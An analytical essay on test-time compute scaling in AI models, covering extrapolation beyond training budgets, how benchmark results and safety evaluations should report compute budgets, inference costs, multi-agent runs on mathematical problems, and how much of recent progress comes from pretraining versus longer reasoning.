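Tillman thinks o1 and R1 could improve only within their training range, and that developers began to master extrapolation beyond that range in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. If so, the rising line in OpenAI's o1 chart is weak evidence of what would have happened at much larger compute budgets. AISI's FrontierMath results fit this timing, since scores for the two oldest models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off earlier than those of their successors. But developers do not publish how much compute they use per task in training, so outsiders cannot tell whether a newer model is extrapolating or was trained on longer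 tasks.

Either explanation would support Brown's statement that plateaus now come later. If models can extrapolate, a user can find new abilities just by paying for longer runs, but otherwise the developer first has to train the models on longer tasks.

### Reporting curves instead of single scores

Brown wants developers to plot scores against tokens, cost or time, or at least to test every model with the same stated budget. Without such a rule, a developer can make a model look better by running it five times and having a judge pick the best answer. A fair comparison would give one run of the same model as much compute as the five runs combined. He says other researchers agree with him but still publish tables of single scores because everyone expects them.

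McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 69% gave no token budget and 93% gave no limit on cost. For example, Google's 2025 launch post for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that thinks for longer than the ordinary model, reports a result on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers found no token, time or cost limit in the post, so readers can't compare the result with another model's score at equal compute.

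Modes like Deep Think also create a problem for safety testing. AI companies have frameworks that require them to check a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it. Brown says most of these frameworks do not adequately address how much test-time compute the tests should use. A developer can add a longer-thinking mode without training a new model, so tests of the original model at its usual compute budget may miss what the new mode can do.

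Brown gives a harmless example of an ability that testers missed. After an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, people got the same disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already public, by asking it to list possible strategies and then telling it to pursue a promising one. They knew that a disproof existed, however, which made it easier to steer the model. Brown guesses that a scaffold that explored every strategy automatically would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000.

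A safety framework that specifies a testing budget still needs a way to decide how large that budget should be. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether models keep solving harder tasks as the budget grows. This works if the gains stop at a level testers can afford. Otherwise, testing has to end while the model is still improving.

### Predicting large budgets from small ones

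For such cases Brown suggests measuring the curve up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest, though he notes that there has been little research on this. He also says the only way to be certain what a model can do in a month or a year is to run it for that long. OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so a newer one could come out before a full test ends.

Extrapolating from a week to a year means a 52-fold increase, which is less than two tenfold steps on a logarithmic axis, but the AISI results show that a projection can fail over a much shorter range. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by only 0.3 points between 16 million and 30 million tokens. A straight line would have predicted about 3.6 points, assuming the scores had risen between 1 million and 10 million tokens by the 13 points that the two software benchmarks seem to have averaged.

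A projection can also miss abilities. The completion rate on The Last Ones was zero below 30 million tokens, so testers could not have used it to predict success with a larger budget. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model finishes gives them a slope to project from, so projections should be more reliable for tasks with partial credit. Tillman's boundary also makes projection harder, because testers cannot use data from below the training budget to predict how far the slope will drop above it, and outside testers do not know where the boundary is.

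Even the small-budget part of a curve depends on how testers measure it. AISI takes its scores for smaller budgets from the early parts of long runs. A model told it has a week may spend the first day exploring, whereas one told it has a day would try to produce an answer sooner. The early part of a long run can therefore understate what the model would achieve on a small budget and make the gains from extra time look larger than they are. Testers could avoid this by doing a separate run for each budget and telling the model its limit, but that costs more.

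Testers can also compare the model's curve with a person's. The expenditure horizon is the largest amount of money at which a model does at least as well as a person with the same budget:

expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the model and the person reach with budget x, and "sup" means the upper limit of the budgets that satisfy the condition. If a model does better than people with any budget up to $500 and people do better with any larger budget, the horizon is $500. The measure works even if both scores keep improving as the budget grows, but testers must pay people to work on the same tasks, and it gives no finite answer when the model is ahead at every budget.

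## What longer thinking costs, and how much of AI progress it explains

Users who rely on longer thinking pay for it on every task. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, based an objection on this recurring cost, using OpenAI's own charts for o1 and o3. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he had already considered what a shift from training to test-time compute would mean for AI policy.

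### What Ord read from OpenAI's charts

The two o1 charts have no numbers on their compute axes, but Ord inferred from the logarithmic scale that each covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. Over that range, more thinking raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, or about 16 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A chart from the o3 launch shows about the same rate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

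Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than the ordinary models they came from. But they needed about 30 times as many tokens per answer to reach their best-known scores. The extra tokens matter more to the total bill than the extra training, because the leading companies already spent more on running models than on training them.

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute only because it started so small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord concluded that further gains from compute would have to come mostly from longer thinking.

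Ord's estimate of a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning is less secure. Each jump between early GPT generations took about 100 times more pretraining. Ord equates that with 1,000 times more thinking, which he equates in turn with a million times more reinforcement learning. But the Hex experiments and the comparison of language models at different token budgets both suggest that about 15 times more thinking replaces 10 times more training. At that rate, 100 times more pretraining is equivalent to 225 times more thinking, or about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning. That is a twentieth of Ord's estimate, though still more than a developer could afford. Ord's ratio between reinforcement learning and thinking also rests largely on one mathematics exam, and a better training algorithm would change it.

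Developers can also avoid paying for the same thinking repeatedly by saving the successful results of long runs and training a model to produce them directly. AlphaGo Zero's developers did this when they trained its network to predict the moves that search had chosen. Suppose a developer pays $1 for each of a million long runs, and the resulting model answers similar questions for 1 cent instead of 30. The developer would recover the $1 million after about 3.4 million queries. This method requires a way to tell which runs succeeded, and harder problems will still require long thinking.

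### Falling prices and growing bills

Brown responds to the cost problem by arguing that any given result soon gets cheaper. On No Priors, he put the price of getting the Erdős disproof from GPT-5.5 at $1,000 to $100,000, and said the cost of such a result falls 10- or 100-fold, sometimes more, with each new release. OpenAI's internal model had found the disproof on a budget he called "dirt cheap".

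If even the lower figure applied generally, with a tenfold fall at each release and a release every two or three months, the falls would compound to between 10,000-fold and a million-fold in a year. By comparison, Epoch AI's price data, published in 2025, showed the cost of matching a fixed test score falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

Brown's rate is more believable for problems that models can barely solve. If a model finds a proof in one attempt out of 1,000, a user pays for about 1,000 attempts. A newer model that succeeds once in ten attempts cuts the bill 100-fold at the same price per attempt. Higher success rates can't keep cutting the bill this much, since even a model that always succeeds would reduce it only another tenfold.

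Cheaper results don't necessarily mean smaller bills, because people move on to harder tasks. Ord has argued that the hourly cost of some models is approaching that of a person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of where the gains come from. A reader of that post proposed comparing how fast the cost per task doubles with how fast task length doubles. If costs double every 4 months and task length every 4.7 months, the cost of replacing an hour of human work rises by about 36% a year. At that rate, a model that starts at a tenth of a person's cost would stay cheaper than the person for about seven years.

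### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, using 130 billion tokens. Brown, who now works on such multi-agent systems, discussed the result with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Agent swarms, alignment, & recursive self-improvement* (2026).

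He explained that the agents were a way to avoid delay, since nobody wants to wait three years for a response. Serial compute is one long run in which each step builds on the last. Parallel compute splits the work among many runs at once, as a company splits work among a team.

The announced figures come to 13 million tokens per agent, produced at about 41 tokens a second. One agent working at that speed would need a century to produce all 130 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the whole effort would cost $1.3 million, more than the $1 million prize. The total would be $130,000 at $1 per million tokens and $3.9 million at $30.

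Working in parallel wastes some of that compute. No agent has all the context that a single long run would have, and agents repeat each other's work and use tokens to communicate. A partial Chinese transcript by 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, includes Brown's figures for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's first released model with a true multi-agent mode. On some benchmarks, four agents finished in about half the time one agent took, so together they used about twice the compute. Sixteen agents showed a similar pattern but were slightly less efficient.

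If every fourfold increase in agents doubled the speed, 10,000 agents would work 100 times faster than one and use 100 times as many tokens. A single agent would have taken about a year to solve Navier–Stokes and used about $13,000 worth of tokens, at $10 per million. OpenAI would have paid an extra $1.29 million to get the answer in four days. But this speedup rate comes from tests with at most 16 agents, so the real extra cost could be much larger, and a single agent might never have found the solution. Brown said OpenAI had not tried the problem with one agent, and that careful comparisons at this scale would be too expensive.

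The penalty also depends on the task. Brown considers web research highly parallel and mathematics quite parallel, but he doubts that 10,000 agents would write a much better novel than one. Even for the Navier–Stokes result, he would give the multi-agent system less than 10% of the credit, and he attributes the result mainly to a very strong general model that could work for a long time. His estimate is informed, and he has reason to favor multi-agent systems, but nobody can check the percentage without the single-agent run.

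### Elapsed time as a limit on progress

Adding agents can't remove some delays. If each test of a new model takes three weeks and has to wait for the result of the last, a research team can run at most 17 in a year. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that elapsed time was the strongest argument for expecting very advanced AI to arrive late.

In 2026 he used the same point against an overnight intelligence explosion, in which a model makes itself smarter, uses its new ability to improve itself again, and far surpasses people within hours. On No Priors, he argued that models reach their greatest intelligence only with a lot of test-time compute, so each round of improvement takes time. He also said that when one part of research becomes 100 times faster, the remaining parts hold it back. A standard formula shows how much:

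overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes half of the work 100 times faster, the whole project gets only about twice as fast. To make the project three times faster, AI would have to make about two thirds of the work 100 times faster. In the September interview, Brown said a threefold acceleration would already be enormous, though he could not rule out a 50% or a tenfold speedup.

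The Navier–Stokes result supports only part of this argument. Brown had tracked how long people take to do the mathematical tasks that models could do, and found that this time grew about tenfold a year. School problems took people 5 seconds, AIME problems 10 minutes and Olympiad problems 100 minutes. He had expected a Millennium problem to be solved around 2028, but Navier–Stokes was solved in 2026, after less than four days of computation. Long thinking therefore did not delay this result, but mathematicians can make progress by thought alone, whereas AI researchers must train models and wait for experiments. Elapsed time is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen overnight, but a weaker reason to expect it to take decades.

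### The Riemann hypothesis and the price of a proof

Brown's example of an answer worth almost any price is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The community behind the proof checker Lean verified the result.

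Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI and ends on November 16 with a proof of the more general hypothesis. It covers 41 days but doesn't give the number of tokens or dollars spent, and the cost could fall anywhere in a huge range. One agent writing nonstop at the Navier–Stokes speed would have produced about 145 million tokens in that time, which would cost about $1,450 at $10 per million. Running 10,000 such agents would have cost about $14.5 million.

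The proof shows that a general AI model could help solve the problem, as Brown had thought possible. It does not show what the answer costs or how much of the success came from thinking longer. An older model with a larger budget might have failed, and Claude might have failed without Alpöge's direction.

### Two periods of faster progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The forum commenter Popst quotes Epoch AI as saying that the best models' rate of improvement on the index nearly doubled in 2024, the year o1 came out. Tillman thinks test-time compute is the likely cause. But Epoch AI cautions that several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and models that wrote out their reasoning. Its index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools,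 showed no acceleration.

Data on pretraining help narrow the possibilities. When a language model predicts a text, researchers can record the probability p it gave to each actual next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the standard measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity:

loss = average of −ln(p)

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses on its own computer code in November 2026, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied the next month. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. It therefore helps separate pretraining progress from everything that comes later.

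The following figures from Kaplan's reply appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points higher on the index, so better pretraining cannot explain the gap. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training, gained 10 points from a 0.028 drop in loss. At that rate, pretraining alone would have had to lower the loss by about 0.043 to match o1's gain and 0.062 to match o3's.

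Work from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, makes it possible to convert those numbers into years of pretraining progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's losses and found that they fell by only 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that pace, matching o1 would have taken about two years of pretraining progress, and matching o3 nearly three. The exchange rate is based on a single pair of models, but these estimates show why reasoning models looked like such a leap. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

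Since February 2026, however, the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster than before. At this rate, pretraining would match o3's gain in about five months. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI's series of major mathematical results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. The recent breakthroughs therefore came from a much better base model as well as longer runs, which fits how Brown divides the credit for Navier–Stokes.

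OpenAI tested the models on a small set of text, and changes in how models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest internal model also shows a large fall in loss and is markedly more capable than the company's best public model. A second company's data make an artifact less likely, although each company uses its own code and only the trends are comparable.

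### What else made the models better

Jakub Pachocki, Brown's colleague and OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining plays the leading role, and that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. This is compatible with Brown's view that GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing from reasoning training. The disagreement is over how much more capable today's base models could become. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

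Pretraining can improve without more training compute. Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. OpenAI's chart can't be used to test this because it plots loss against dates. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

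AI may also be speeding up the search for those methods. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below 50% after accounting for the extra compute used for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labor alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both labor and compute doubles it. Agents that think for hours add to the labor, so test-time compute may contribute indirectly to better pretraining. But that cannot explain the acceleration of 2024, which Popst says began at least 18 months before AI coding tools were much help to researchers.

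### Why the causes are hard to separate

Better training makes extra thinking more productive, so the total improvement is more than the sum of the gains from each alone. Suppose an old model scores 40 with little thinking and 50 with a lot, while a new model scores 50 and 75. Switching to the new model adds 10 points if thinking stays low, and thinking longer adds 10 points with the old model, but doing both adds 35.

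Giving the old model more time to think adds 10 points, and the better training then adds the other 25, so thinking seems to explain 29% of the progress. But if the better training comes first, it adds 10 points and the extra thinking adds 25, so thinking seems to explain 71%. Both calculations are correct, because 15 of the points appear only when the two changes are combined.

Real comparisons are also difficult because turning off a model's thinking mode does not return it to its earlier state. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's, so some of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to reinforcement learning came from extra tokens. After accounting for length, Ord concluded that longer chains of thought produced most of the improvement.

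Comparing a model with itself at higher compute isolates the effect of thinking time better, and that effect can be small on average. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147.1 on its index and o3-pro, a version that thinks for longer, at 147.5. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro 150.3. Both differences are within the margin of error. An index of many benchmarks can obscure large gains on a few very hard tasks, but the scores suggest that extra thinking at the top settings explains little of the index's rise between model generations.

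A developer could settle much of the question with a controlled experiment. The developer would take an old and a new base model, make two versions of each, one with reasoning training and one without, and test all four at the same series of token budgets. Comparing the base models would show the effect of pretraining, and comparing the two versions of each would show the effect of reinforcement learning at a fixed budget. Each model's scores across the budgets would show how much it gains from longer thinking, and comparing those gains between models would show how much of the benefit depends on better training. Outsiders can't do this with the leading models because companies rarely release the base versions.
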